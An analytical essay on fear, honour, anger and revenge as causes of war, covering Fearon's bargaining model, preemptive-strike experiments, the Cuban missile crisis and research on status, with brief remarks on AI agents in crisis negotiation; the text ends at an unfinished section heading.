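# Fear, honour, anger and revenge as causes of war, and what becomes of them in AI agents

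## Why rational states should settle, and where emotions enter

According to some of the oldest explanations of war, people and the states they lead fight because they are afraid, because someone has slighted or humiliated them, or because they want revenge. These emotions may also keep the peace, since an opponent who expects an angry response has a reason not to attack. AI agents that negotiate or advise in a crisis may lack these emotions, or may have picked up something like them in training. To tell which, we need to know what the emotions do in human conflict and whether war can happen without them.

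Thucydides, the Athenian historian of the war between Athens and Sparta (431–404 BC), gives the classical list of motives. In his account of a debate at Sparta before the war, Athenian envoys say they acquired and kept their empire out of fear, honour and interest. Thomas Hobbes, who had translated Thucydides into English, gave a similar list in *Leviathan* (1651). His principal causes of quarrel are competition, which makes men attack for gain; diffidence, an old word for distrust, which makes them attack for safety; and glory, which makes them attack for reputation. In both lists, fear can mean either the emotion or a judgement that a neighbour is dangerous, which someone could hold without feeling any emotion.

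An emotion is a reaction to something that matters to the person who has it. It usually involves a feeling, and it redirects attention and prepares the person for a particular kind of action. Psychologists explain which emotion arises by appraisal, which is how a person interprets an event, including who caused it, how certain it is and who controls it. A shooting at a border may frighten a government that sees it as the start of something it cannot control, and anger one that sees it as the deliberate act of a known culprit.

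Whether people accept a bad offer depends partly on whether they can blame someone for it. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division of some money and the other accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. Rick and Loewenstein (2008) report in *The Role of Emotion in Economic Behavior* that responders frequently reject offers of less than a fifth of the money. They also describe a variant by Blount, who told some responders that a random process would set the offer. Those responders settled for significantly less than responders who thought a person had chosen it, even though the same offer gave both groups the same amount of money.

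### Fearon's puzzle

Modern theorists of war set all this aside and ask whether leaders with no such reactions would still fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) starts from the fact that war brings losses to both sides, whoever wins. Both would do better to agree in advance on the outcome that fighting would bring and avoid those losses. An explanation of war therefore has to show what stops them from agreeing, not just that each side had something to gain by fighting.

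In his model, states A and B dispute something divisible, such as territory, with a total value of 1. A settlement gives A a share x and leaves 1 − x for B. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and the war costs the two sides cA and cB. On average, war is worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. If neither side likes risk, both prefer any x between p − cA and p + cB to war. These settlements make up the bargaining range.

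Suppose that A would win a war with probability 0.6, and that fighting would bring losses of 0.10 to A and 0.15 to B. War is then worth 0.50 to A, which will accept no smaller share. It is worth 0.25 to B, which will therefore concede up to 0.75. Both would accept any share for A between 0.50 and 0.75. The width of this range, 0.25, is the sum of the two losses. If A were stronger, it would get a better deal, but the range would not narrow.

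Why, then, do states fight? Fearon finds two explanations that he thinks convincing and a third that is only logically sound.

The first obstacle to a settlement is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and willingness to fight that the other does not, and each has reasons to misrepresent them. If A asked for less whenever B said it was ready to fight, B would say so whether or not it was true, and A would learn nothing. In July 1914 Russian officials told Germany that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. The German foreign secretary, who knew that Russia had every reason to say so, expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A signal is informative only if a bluffer would be unwilling to send it, and the usual signals of this kind, such as mobilising troops, themselves bring a risk of war.

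A commitment problem arises when a deal fails because one side will later have reason to break it. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each shoot the other in the back given the chance. Suppose that A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if B does. A will now attack unless its share is at least 0.65, and B will attack if A's share is more than 0.60. Both still prefer some peaceful settlements to war, but none of those settlements would hold. A similar problem arises when one side is growing stronger and cannot commit to making no further demands later.

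Fearon doubts the explanation that some stakes cannot be divided. Two princes cannot share a throne, and a dispute over Spain's set off the Franco-Prussian war. But states can usually add money or other issues to a deal, and he notes that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate contracts they would otherwise have fought over. When states cannot divide a stake, the reason is generally something other than its nature. One of his examples suggests a role for emotion, since princes bought, sold and partitioned land before the age of nationalism, and leaders since have found that much harder.

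### A value for fighting itself

Fearon's proof that a range exists depends on war having a net cost for both sides. He states the exception in half a sentence: it fails if states enjoy fighting "for its own sake, as a consumption good". Anger, hatred or a thirst for glory could supply that enjoyment. Write vA and vB for the value that each side places on the fighting itself, apart from anything it might win. A now needs at least p − cA + vA, and B concedes at most p + cB − vB. With the numbers used above:

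| vA | vB | A needs at least | B concedes at most | Settlements left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 to 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.65 | none |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.75 | none |

The range closes once vA + vB exceeds 0.25, the combined cost of war. It makes no difference how the total divides between the two sides, so one sufficiently vengeful state can make war unavoidable with a neighbour that wants none. Below the threshold the emotion causes no war on its own. It moves the terms instead, and a state with a modest and visible appetite for fighting gets a better settlement than a placid one, which is the starting point for the idea that emotions serve as commitment devices. It also gives leaders a reason to exaggerate their anger, so that private information comes back in by another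 door. (A formal model of anger would let v rise with the offence. Here it is fixed.)

The combined figure of 0.25 assumes that leaders feel all the costs of war. Fearon leaves aside wars in which leaders take the benefits while soldiers and citizens bear the costs, though he thinks such wars are very important in practice. If the leaders on both sides feel only a fifth of the costs in the example, the combined figure falls to 0.05, and a fairly small grudge is enough to prevent a settlement.

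Two other effects of emotion are easy to confuse with a value for fighting. An emotion may make the stake itself more valuable, as when a nation comes to see a province as sacred. Fearon measures costs relative to the stakes, so if the province becomes worth twice as much to both sides, each side's cost of war halves. The range then shrinks to between 0.55 and 0.675, but it cannot vanish this way however valuable the province becomes. An emotion may also make peace painful. The lecture notes *The Causes of War* add "costs of peace" to Fearon's list of mechanisms. Living beside an unpunished enemy could be such a cost, and it would have exactly the same effect in the arithmetic as v.

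None of this shows that many governments have had a v large enough to matter. Fearon writes that almost all historians who have closely studied the Russo-Japanese war of 1904 agree that the Japanese government did not want war for its own sake.

### Beliefs, risk and patience

An emotion can also close the range without changing either side's aims, most directly by changing their estimates of who would win. If pride raises A's estimate of its own chances from 0.6 to 0.75, and B's estimate of its own from 0.4 to 0.55, A will hold out for 0.65 but B will concede only 0.60. In general, the range disappears when the sum of the two estimates exceeds 1 by more than the combined cost of war.

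Fearon accepts that emotion can make states too optimistic about a war. He quotes the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who blamed pre-war optimism on "moods which cannot be grounded in fact", and replies only that this is not a rationalist explanation. Two rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate, so rational disagreement has to come from private information. In a real case, it is difficult to tell whether emotion or private information was responsible, because contempt for an enemy and ignorance of its strength can lead to the same mistake. In 1904 the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, while Russian leaders were almost certain of victory. Fearon attributes the gap to Japan's secrecy and better intelligence. One of the historians he cites adds that many Russians held the Japanese army in contempt, but suspects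 that Japanese concealment was behind that too.

Attitudes to risk also affect whether states can settle, separately from their beliefs. Fearon assumes that leaders do not like to gamble when they could lose a war, and he names Hitler as a possible exception. Suppose A does like to gamble and values a share of the territory at its square, so that half is worth only a quarter as much as the whole. War is still worth 0.50 to A, but a settlement now has to give A a share of about 0.71 to be worth as much, so the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war narrows to between 0.71 and 0.75. If B values shares the same way, no settlement is acceptable to both.

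Emotions can change this attitude without changing the estimate of danger. Rick and Loewenstein report an experiment in which sexually aroused men were less likely to say they would use a condom, though they were no less likely to acknowledge the risk of pregnancy. The choices were hypothetical and very different from decisions about war. In another experiment, the amount people would pay to avoid an electric shock depended little on its probability, whereas the amount they would pay to avoid losing $20 depended heavily on the odds. A leader who dreaded an attack in the same way would react to a small chance of it almost as strongly as to a large one.

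Patience has an effect that is easy to get backwards. In Fearon's model of preventive war, A wins with probability p1 today and with a higher probability p2 from the next period on. The weight that the states put on the next period, relative to the present one, is δ (between 0 and 1). The declining state B attacks now if

δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)²

If p1 = 0.6, p2 = 0.8, cB = 0.15 and δ = 0.9, the left side is 0.12 and the right side is 0.0015, so B attacks. If δ is 0.7 instead, the left side is negative and B accepts its decline. An emotion that focuses attention on the present would therefore remove this motive for war. It would also weaken any truce that depends on the value of future dealings, so its overall effect could go either way. Some evidence suggests that emotions do shorten time horizons. In a brain-imaging study that Rick and Loewenstein describe, regions associated with emotion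 responded most when a reward was available immediately, and people whose deliberative regions were more active tended to wait for the larger sum.

### Emotions from the dispute and moods from outside it

Rick and Loewenstein distinguish expected emotions, which a person predicts will follow from an outcome, from immediate emotions, which the person feels while choosing. Some immediate emotions are integral, meaning they come from thinking about the decision itself, as when a minister grows angry over the insult that the cabinet is discussing. Others are incidental, meaning they come from something unrelated to the decision, such as a bad night, a family quarrel or a lost election.

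Rational choice theory can easily account for expected emotions, since someone who foresees the satisfaction of revenge can count it among the benefits. Incidental emotions are a deeper problem, because they affect a choice despite having nothing to do with its consequences. For example, stock markets fall after a country's football team is knocked out of a major tournament. In an experiment closer to war, Andrade and Ariely made people happy or angry before an ultimatum game in which they were offered $4 out of $20. The happy people were less likely than the angry ones to reject the offer.

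A state facing an angry rival can apologise or avoid giving offence, and so reduce anger that the dispute has caused, but it can do very little about a mood the rival's leader was already in, and may not know that the mood exists. No comparable experiment ends in a real war, so how much incidental moods contribute to wars is unknown.

### Do emotions only relabel preferences?

A sceptic could accept all of the above and still say that emotion explains nothing. If a leader attacked for revenge, the sceptic could argue, he preferred revenge to peace, and the ordinary model can represent that preference as vA.

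This worry has some merit, because an analyst who can choose the number after the event can make it fit any war. Even the political scientist Jonathan Mercer, a critic of the rationalists, warns in *Rationality and Psychology in International Politics* (2005) that adding such values to a utility function risks arguments that nothing could refute. But he finds the same fault in the standard approach, which infers people's preferences from their actions and then uses those preferences to explain the actions. He also objects to treating greed as rational and anger as a lapse, when both are emotions. So v seems to need independent evidence, gathered before the fighting starts. Appraisal helps because it predicts which events should arouse anger and which should not.

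Mercer's main reply is that emotion is part of how people form beliefs, as well as a source of their wants. He defines an emotional belief as a generalisation about the lasting inner properties of something, held with a certainty beyond the evidence. Trust is his chief example. People give those they trust the benefit of the doubt and suspect even the good deeds of those they distrust. *Emotional Beliefs* (Mercer 2010) extends the argument to credibility. Whether a threat seems credible to someone depends on which evidence they select, how they interpret it and how they assess the risk, all of which draw on emotion.

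If that is right, the relabelling fails, because adjusting what a leader wants cannot capture a change in what he thinks is true. It also weakens Fearon's claim that two rational sides would agree if they pooled their information, since two governments could read the same file on a troop exercise and disagree more afterwards. Marcus Holmes also points to "aliefs", automatic intuitions that can contradict a person's explicit beliefs. A minister who believes a rival is bluffing might still react as though an attack were coming. The philosopher Miriam Schleifer McCormick, in *The divide between belief and emotion is an illusion*, classes belief itself as an emotion, a stronger claim than Mercer's argument needs.

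Mercer is more confident than his evidence warrants. He relies on the neurologist Antonio Damasio, whose patient "Elliot" kept his intelligence and memory after surgery for a brain tumour but lost his emotions, and then made a series of ruinous decisions. Another patient spent nearly half an hour weighing two dates for an appointment. In a related card game, patients with damage to part of the frontal lobe went back to the losing decks sooner than healthy players did. Rick and Loewenstein find Damasio's theory appealing but note that the card study has drawn compelling criticism. Even if a person with no emotions chooses badly, it does not follow that a frightened or furious one chooses well. The social theorist Jon Elster, whom Mercer cites as an opponent, holds that emotions solve only the problems they create. Mercer answers that people in experiments often cooperate where the rational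 strategy is to cheat, and commonly do better as a result.

The argument most weakens the idea of private information. Fearon supposes that each side knows how far it would go and hides it. Farley, in *Let's Emote, and See What Happens*, summarises another of Mercer's arguments, that people treat their own emotional reactions as evidence of what they want, as when someone tosses a coin and learns from his disappointment which side he was hoping for. Leaders may therefore not know beforehand how they will respond. *Affective Politics After 9/11* describes strong reactions as temporarily taking over a person's thoughts and desires without following from any standing goal. It cites Mercer's view that emotion, heightened by surprise, helped turn American plans towards defending South Korea when the North invaded in 1950. Fearon lists the same war among those commonly attributed to miscalculation,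 because North Korea misjudged America's willingness to fight. If Mercer is right, even an honest answer from American leaders the week before the invasion would have misled the North Koreans.

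## Fear as a cause of attack and of restraint

A frightened government may attack before its enemy can, or it may drop a quarrel it would otherwise have pursued. Its response depends partly on how people judge danger when they are afraid, and partly on what the situation allows them to do about it.

Frightened people see events as uncertain and outside their control, while angry people feel sure of what has happened and think that individuals determine how things turn out. In *How Cognition Became Hot*, an interview with Scarantino (2016), the psychologist Jennifer Lerner explains that each emotion inclines people to see later events the same way. Earlier research had found that hazards look worse to people who do not understand them or feel unable to control them. Both are true of frightened people, so they should see more danger even in matters unrelated to what scared them, while angry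 people should see less. In Lerner's doctoral experiments, fearful people did make pessimistic judgements about the future, and angry people made optimistic ones.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Lerner could test the idea on people who already had strong feelings about the danger. For *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003), she and her colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans, who answered at home through their televisions that November. In pilot tests, the team had found some news clips that aroused fear and others that aroused anger, as Lerner recalls in a passage quoted in Schneier's *Security Perception* (2008). Fear induced in the experiment raised people's estimates of risk and made them plan more precautions, and induced anger did the opposite. The same pattern appeared with the emotions that respondents already had.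 Men were less pessimistic than women, and differences in emotion accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the gap.

Respondents put their own chance of being directly affected by a terrorist attack within a year at 20 per cent, and the average American's at 48 per cent, according to The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003). In a country of about 285 million people, even the lower figure implies some 57 million affected. *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) found in the same sample that judgements of terrorist risks varied with whether people were within 100 miles of the World Trade Center, while judgements of routine risks, such as other violent crime, did not, so the answers reflected more than general alarm.

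*Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (ScienceNOW, 2003) reports that angry respondents saw less danger than fearful ones but supported tougher policies. Fear made terrorism look more threatening and led to precautions, but it was anger that made people want to hit back. Fear can start a war only when people see an attack as a precaution.

### When the first blow is a form of protection

Psychologists have usually listed three responses to fear: fight, flight and freezing. Shelley Taylor and colleagues added a fourth, "tend and befriend", in which people protect their dependants and look for allies. A person who can leave has little need to fight. A state cannot move away from its neighbour, but it can pull back troops, concede a point or find an ally. Attack becomes tempting when these options seem unavailable and striking first makes a side safer, as in Fearon's example of two gunslingers.

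The psychologist David Winter gives two examples in Jervis, McDermott and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 28* (2019). Helmuth von Moltke, the German chief of staff in 1914, had two nervous breakdowns during the mobilisation. Yet when the Kaiser briefly called off the western half of the campaign, Moltke protested that the plan could not change. In 1941 General Douglas MacArthur made no decision for more than six hours after hearing of the attack on Pearl Harbor, which made the Japanese raids on the Philippines later that day far more destructive. That looks like freezing, though confusion would have produced the same delay.

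The preemptive strike game recreates in a laboratory a situation that neither side can leave. In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) gave two players 1,500 yen each and 60 seconds in which either could press a button. If neither pressed, both kept their money. The first to press paid 100 yen and cost the other player 1,000, and the other player could no longer strike back. Nobody could make money by pressing, yet about half the players pressed. When only one player in the pair could press, just 1 of 26 did. This is evidence against spite (a preference for another's loss that needs no past wrong) as the main motive, because a spiteful player with the only button could have pressed without risk of retaliation.

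In *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017), the same team repeated the game with 176 Japanese students and lower stakes. The instructions avoided words such as "attack" and "defense". The students were grouped by whether they preferred Klee's or Kandinsky's paintings. This time 19.3 per cent pressed the button, and the rate was the same whether the other player belonged to their own group or the other one. Only 5 of the 176 said that a successful strike would please them more than mutual restraint.

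This result could reflect fear or just a calculation of expected earnings. Let q be the probability that the other player intends to press, and assume each player has an even chance of being first when both press. In the original game, a player can expect 1,500 − 1,000q yen by waiting and 1,400 − 450q by pressing. In the replication, the figures are 1,000 − 500q and 900 − 200q.

| Version of the game | Damage from a strike | Pressing pays if q is above | Share who pressed |
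|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, first study | 1,000 of 1,500 yen | 0.18 | 50% |
| 2013, second study | 1,000 of 1,500 yen | 0.18 | 30% |
| 2017 | 500 of 1,000 yen | 0.33 | 19% |

In her thesis, *The Preemptive Strike Game*, Simunovic calls passivity clearly the better choice. On these numbers, that is true only for the 2017 study. In both earlier studies, so many people pressed that an unemotional player who accurately judged how likely others were to press would have pressed too. Mifune and colleagues suggest that fewer people pressed in 2017 because a smaller loss is less frightening, but the higher threshold would also explain it.

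In the questionnaire, students who pressed rated their concern that the other would press first at 5.47 on a seven-point scale, against 3.72 for those who waited. Their ratings of how anxious they were about it differed less, at 4.62 against 3.80. "Concern" could mean an expectation held without emotion, so the anxiety ratings are better evidence about fear as an emotion, and they show a modest difference.

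Experimenters have also tried to arouse fear directly. In a series of five studies, most of them using this game, a higher risk of being attacked led to more strikes, but fear itself had no consistent relation to how often players struck. Players who first recalled a hopeful experience struck less often than players who recalled a frightening or happy one, and less often than a control group. In one study, loss of hope accounted for part of the effect of higher risk on strikes. Hope involves as much uncertainty about the future as fear does, so uncertainty alone does not seem to make people strike. It may matter whether they can imagine a good outcome.

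A remembered fright is a poor substitute for fear of the person at the other button, so these results do not rule out fear as a cause of attack. Lerner's findings suggest that fear could raise someone's estimate of q from, say, 0.10 to 0.25, which would be enough to make pressing worthwhile in the original game. But no experiment here tests, in the same people, both whether fear raises the estimate and whether the higher estimate leads them to press. In Song (2023), *Preemptive Strikes or not*, people playing in groups felt intense fear and intense hope whenever they faced a threat, but they became more willing to strike only in the two experiments that gave the groups features of real ones, such as punishment or a leader.

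### Arousal and the long view

A surprise attack is an immediate danger. In Fearon's other commitment problem, a rival grows stronger over time, so a leader must reason about a future danger. A leader who gives the future little weight may accept relative decline instead of fighting.

In *Emotions and the Micro-Foundations of Commitment Problems*, Renshon, Lee and Tingley (2017) ran two laboratory experiments on bargaining of this sort. They measured emotional arousal by skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly. As the theory predicts, people rejected offers when they expected their opponent's power to increase. But when the shift in power was large, arousal interfered with their ability to look ahead and reason backwards, and the researchers suggest that aroused people are therefore less prone to commitment problems. In the second experiment, they imitated the way institutions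 can solve such problems, and this worked on individuals too.

Together with Lerner's results, this suggests that fear pushes hardest towards war when the danger is close, and much less when the danger is a slow decline. It does not prove that fear prevents preventive war, because skin conductance also rises with excitement and anger, and a player who accepts a bad deal without thinking ahead is not really being cautious.

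### Cuba, October 1962

On 16 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He reacted at first with anger as well as fear, telling his national security adviser, "He can't do that to me!" According to Time, he and his advisers agreed that morning that the United States would have to bomb the missiles and invade Cuba. Six days later he announced a naval blockade instead. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba and a private commitment to dismantle American missiles in Turkey.

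Blight, in *The Shattered Crystal Ball*, argues that fear did much to bring about this outcome. Political theorists had supposed that past leaders would never have gone to war if a crystal ball had shown them the consequences. Blight believes that the leaders of 1962 did look into one, saw the future shatter and stepped back. The American Scholar's review of *Nuclear Folly* quotes the historian Serhii Plokhy to similar effect: there was no shooting war because both men feared nuclear weapons and dreaded their use. Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, adds that at the peak of the crisis the participants stopped distinguishing between what was possible and what was probable. The two leaders then treated the dread of an accidental nuclear war as a common enemy. (Language models in simulated crises have expressed little of this horror.)

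If that is right, what the leaders were afraid of matters as much as how afraid they were. In the strike game, the danger is the other player, and pressing the button removes it. The danger in Cuba was war, which an air strike would have made more likely. There was also a way to avoid war. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, advised Kennedy to make it easy for Khrushchev to back down, and thought Khrushchev would need to be able to say that he had saved Cuba. Khrushchev later gave his colleagues that justification.

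Robin Markwica's theory of emotional choice is the fullest attempt to trace such effects. He argues that leaders' norms and identities combine with five emotions (fear, anger, hope, pride and humiliation) to shape what they want, and hence whether they yield to a threat. One implication is that a government making threats must frighten its target enough to make it comply, but not so much that it fights. His doctoral thesis, *The passions of power politics* (2014), examines nine of Khrushchev's decisions in the missile crisis and ten of Saddam Hussein's in the Gulf conflict of 1990–91. He concludes that the emotions had little or no effect on about a third of these decisions and mattered about as much as other factors in another third. In the rest, some of the emotions were the main influence.

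Markwica has since changed his mind about the most important of these decisions. His book attributed Khrushchev's withdrawal of the missiles partly to a flight response, but in his reply to Jervis and colleagues he says that the record fits "tend and befriend" better. Khrushchev spoke of having "to save the world" and of a "common cause" with Kennedy, whom he wanted to help against the hardliners in Washington. The revision exposes a weakness. If fear can lead to fighting, fleeing, freezing or making friends, finding one of these responses afterwards is a weak test of the theory. Leckband (2025), in *The Intensity of Fear in International Crises*, proposes that the intensity of the fear determines the response, but intensity is even harder to establish from an archive. Much of the evidence for Khrushchev's feelings comes from memoirs, including his son's, and Winter warns that Khrushchev's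 fall from power two years after the crisis probably influenced them.

The simpler reading is that both men weighed the likely gains and losses. If removing the missiles was worth 1 unit to Kennedy and a nuclear war would be a loss of 1,000, then an air strike that added even a 1 per cent risk of such a war carried an expected loss of 10. He could reject the strike on those grounds without feeling any dread. The discussions in Washington fit this reading fairly well. As Alexander George describes the choice, an air strike or invasion meant heavy casualties and a grave risk of a strong Soviet response, while a blockade might get the missiles out without either.

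Katzenstein rejects both this reading and its opposite. He argues that the United States' 17-to-1 advantage in nuclear weapons should have deterred Khrushchev from sending the missiles and encouraged Kennedy to take larger risks, and that leaders in a panic should have struck first. Neither objection is decisive. The ratio is a poor measure of the damage the surviving Soviet weapons could do to American cities, and Katzenstein notes that French and British experts in the 1950s thought ten to fifteen thermonuclear weapons would make normal life in their countries impossible. The objection about panic assumes that fear leads only to fighting.

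His account of the economist Thomas Schelling is more telling. Schelling understood the costs of nuclear war as well as anyone, yet during the crisis he felt exuberant about Khrushchev's coming defeat and could not see why the President's circle was so anxious. In his view, people standing at a kerb do not fear the traffic, because they know not to step into it. So someone who made the same calculation without the dread could be much more confident. But Schelling did not have to decide, and he later conceded that "the stress of responsibility" might make a great difference.

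The timing of Khrushchev's retreat is consistent with both fear and calculation. On 24 October he took Kennedy's latest letter to mean that the United States was preparing for war, according to JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, and by the time he met the Soviet leadership on the 25th he had decided to remove at least some of the missiles. He therefore did not give way only in the alarm of 27 October, the tensest day, though that alarm may have hurried him into accepting terms. Kennedy's change of course is harder to explain by the expected destruction alone, since a nuclear war would have been just as terrible on the day he favoured bombing. He later said that if he had had to act in the first 24 hours, he did not think he would have chosen as prudently. In the days that followed, he had time to learn more about the risks and his anger had time to cool.

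## Honour, status and humiliation as motives for war

When Kennedy complained that Khrushchev "can't do that to me", he was reacting to an affront as well as a danger. Leaders seldom say exactly how much such an affront matters to them, but in 1965 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, drafted a memorandum that divided American aims in Vietnam by percentage (reproduced in Masterson 2018). He gave 10 per cent to a better life for the South Vietnamese, 20 per cent to keeping their territory out of Chinese hands, and 70 per cent to avoiding "a humiliating US defeat (to our reputation as a guarantor)". The last aim combines an emotion with an asset. Humiliation requires feelings, but a government could value its reputation as a guarantor without having any.

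Four ideas are often confused. Status is an actor's rank in the eyes of others. Honour is a claim to respect that obliges its holder to answer insults, even when doing so leaves the holder worse off. Humiliation is the emotion of being lowered in standing, usually in front of others and undeservedly. A reputation for resolve is others' belief that an actor will fight, which is useful because it affects how those others behave later.

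### One insult, four explanations

In July 1870 the French ambassador approached King Wilhelm of Prussia at the spa town of Ems and asked him to promise that none of his relatives would ever again be a candidate for the Spanish throne. The king declined. Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian chief minister, shortened the telegram reporting the meeting so that the king seemed to have dismissed the ambassador curtly, and gave it to the press. France declared war within a week. Lebow, in *The Past and Future of War* (2010), treats Prussia as the real initiator of the war because the telegram provoked France into declaring it.

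| If France cared about | The telegram mattered because | France might have settled for | It would have mattered little if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Prussia no longer deferred to the leading power in Europe | a public sign that France still came first | other governments had gone on ranking France first |
| Honour | it called for an answer | an apology, or a fight, even a losing one | custom had not treated it as an insult |
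| Humiliation | the French felt belittled in front of Europe | whatever restored their pride, perhaps a victory over someone else | the French had shrugged it off |
| Reputation for resolve | Prussia might press harder next time | any outcome that looked firm | France had expected no more disputes |

Any of the four motives could have pushed France towards war, so we cannot infer which was at work from the declaration of war alone. The motives differ in which other outcomes France would have accepted. A brave defeat, for example, would satisfy honour but be a disaster for rank.

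The political scientist Barry O'Neill has explained how a challenge to honour works. *Reputation and Status as Motives for War* (Dafoe, Renshon and Huth, 2014) draws on his distinction between personal honour, meaning whether someone has certain good qualities, and social honour, meaning whether a group believes he has them. The qualities differ between cultures but generally include keeping commitments, using force against those who transgress, and caring about being thought honourable. An insult calls all of this into question. If the target does not respond, others take that as evidence that he lacks these qualities, so he must act or lose respect, even though he did nothing to bring about the choice. In many cultures, people who see someone act like a coward also trust his word less.

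Publicity makes an insult worse. O'Neill argues that a humiliation does much less damage when the people who saw it do not know whether anyone else did. Only a few people at Ems knew that the king had declined a request, but after Bismarck's telegram, newspaper readers across France knew of a snub and knew that other readers had heard of it too.

Convention determines what counts as a challenge. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of the Senkaku Islands, which both Japan and China claim. Failing to defend the islands would do little harm to America's reputation if nobody thinks its commitment to Japan covers them, but much more if other governments think it does. Convention also determines what counts as an insult, so a quarrel over honour can disappear when customs change, without either side conceding anything.

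### Why rank is harder to share than land

The usual explanation for wars over status is incomplete. It holds that status is zero-sum, because one state can rise in a ranking only if at least one other falls. But land is zero-sum too, and the two states in Fearon's model can still divide it in ways that both prefer to war.

The greater difficulty is that a place in a ranking can't be divided. If the stake in the earlier example is first place, A gets either 1 or 0, and both are outside the range of 0.50 to 0.75. A could still take first place and compensate B with something worth between 0.25 and 0.50, or the two could draw lots.

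These remedies work for a Mafia contract, but they may destroy the value of a rank. A state's rank consists of what other states believe about its standing, so one party to a dispute cannot hand it to the other. Onlookers who learn that A bought B's deference may think no better of A, and nobody would respect a state more for winning a coin toss. But they do treat victory in war as evidence of which state ranks higher. War, though wasteful, would then be one of the few ways to settle rank that other states accept.

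Honour can be even harder to bargain over. Lebow argues that people win it only by facing risk. If so, no peaceful settlement can supply it, however generous, and the desire for honour can lead people to value fighting itself, which can eliminate the bargaining range.

Some kinds of status are less scarce. Recognition as a great power is more like membership of a club, where each new member only slightly lowers the standing of the others. According to Lebow, existing great powers generally accept successful newcomers, as they did Germany after 1870 and Japan after 1905. A state may also be content to lead on some other measure. Conflict is more likely when the ranking is unclear, because two states can then each sincerely believe that the other should give way.

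### How many wars were about standing?

To count the motives for war, Lebow listed the interstate wars since 1648 that killed at least 1,000 people in combat and involved at least one rising, great or dominant power. Of the roughly 150 interstate wars in the period, 94 met these criteria. He then used histories and documents to decide who had started each of the 94 and why.

| Motive | Times coded | Share of the 107 motives | Share of the 94 wars |
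|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 62 | 58% | 66% |
| Security | 19 | 18% | 20% |
| Revenge | 11 | 10% | 12% |
| Material interest | 8 | 7% | 9% |
| Other | 7 | 7% | 7% |

Some wars had more than one motive, so the last column adds up to more than 100 per cent. The 58 per cent figure is Lebow's. Standing was a motive in 11 of 16 wars in the eighteenth century, 21 of 24 in the nineteenth and 17 of 31 in the twentieth, so absolute monarchs were not the only rulers who fought for it.

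Lebow alone assigned the motives, to test his own theory, so his coding may be biased towards it. He says he leaned the other way and credited other motives wherever he could. For example, he coded the First World War as a war of both security and standing, though he thinks standing mattered more. Another historian would have to move 22 of the 62 cases from standing to security for security to come out ahead. That is a lot, but the cases are not independent. A historian who thought Louis XIV mainly wanted defensible frontiers would move several at once.

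His categories also don't match the four ideas neatly. "Standing" covers both rank and honour, while "revenge" consists almost entirely of wars to recover lost territory, many of which another scholar might attribute to interest or security. His totals are inconsistent too, with 107 initiators in one place and 120 in another, and both 18 and 19 security cases.

Lebow concedes that he studies only the states that start wars, and that security matters more to those they attack. A reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly notes that he leaves out many smaller conflicts, and finds debatable his claim that he needs no significance tests because he has every relevant war rather than a sample. I think the lack of peaceful cases is a more serious gap than the missing tests. If leaders cared about standing in two-thirds of all their disputes, including those they settled, that concern would appear in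 two-thirds of wars even if it had caused none of them.

### When recognition falls short

Jonathan Renshon's *Fighting for Status* offers a fairer test by comparing states that have reason to feel slighted with states that do not. He measures a state's recognition by the diplomats other governments send to it, and gives more weight to those from high-standing governments. In 1817, for example, a British envoy was a better sign of importance than a Swedish one. He then compares each state's recognition with its capabilities. A state that ranks third among its peers in power but seventh in recognition has a status deficit, and Renshon expects its leaders to resent it. He ranks states among their peers because leaders seem to care about their place in a particular group. China's leaders, for example, are more likely to compare their country with the United States than with Belize.

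Renshon finds that states with larger status deficits are significantly more likely to start wars and lesser military disputes. He also finds that starting a conflict and winning one both bring a state more recognition over the next five and ten years. In a roundtable on the book at H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for scholars of international relations, Joslyn Barnhart drew attention to Renshon's claim that all states care about status, including those far from the top.

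This evidence depends on diplomats being a good measure of esteem. *The Determinants of Diplomatic Dyads* (2005) found that trade predicted where states sent ambassadors, but military capabilities did not do so consistently. Governments were also less likely to send ambassadors to countries in civil war, and pairs of democracies or pairs of autocracies were more likely to exchange them. A state with few embassies may therefore be one that trades little and has less to lose by fighting, whatever its leaders feel about their rank. A loss of trust could also both drive diplomats away and make war more likely. Victorious states may gain diplomats simply because other governments have more business with a state that has just shown it can beat its neighbours.

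Other researchers have reached different conclusions from similar data. Choi, writing in the *Journal of Peace Research*, sees no clear consensus on whether status concerns lead to conflict. Her analysis of nearly 200 years of disputes focuses on changes in a state's status rather than the gap between the status it has and the status it expects. She finds that states become more likely to start conflicts as their ties to several diplomatic communities weaken. A book by Duque, reviewed by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, casts doubt on the idea that states can win status by effort. In Duque's account, recognition came to depend on closeness to the West and its values, and costly bids for it, such as building nuclear weapons, rarely worked. This does not quite contradict Renshon, since building weapons is different from winning a war, but it suggests that many states try to raise their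 status and fail.

### After a humiliation

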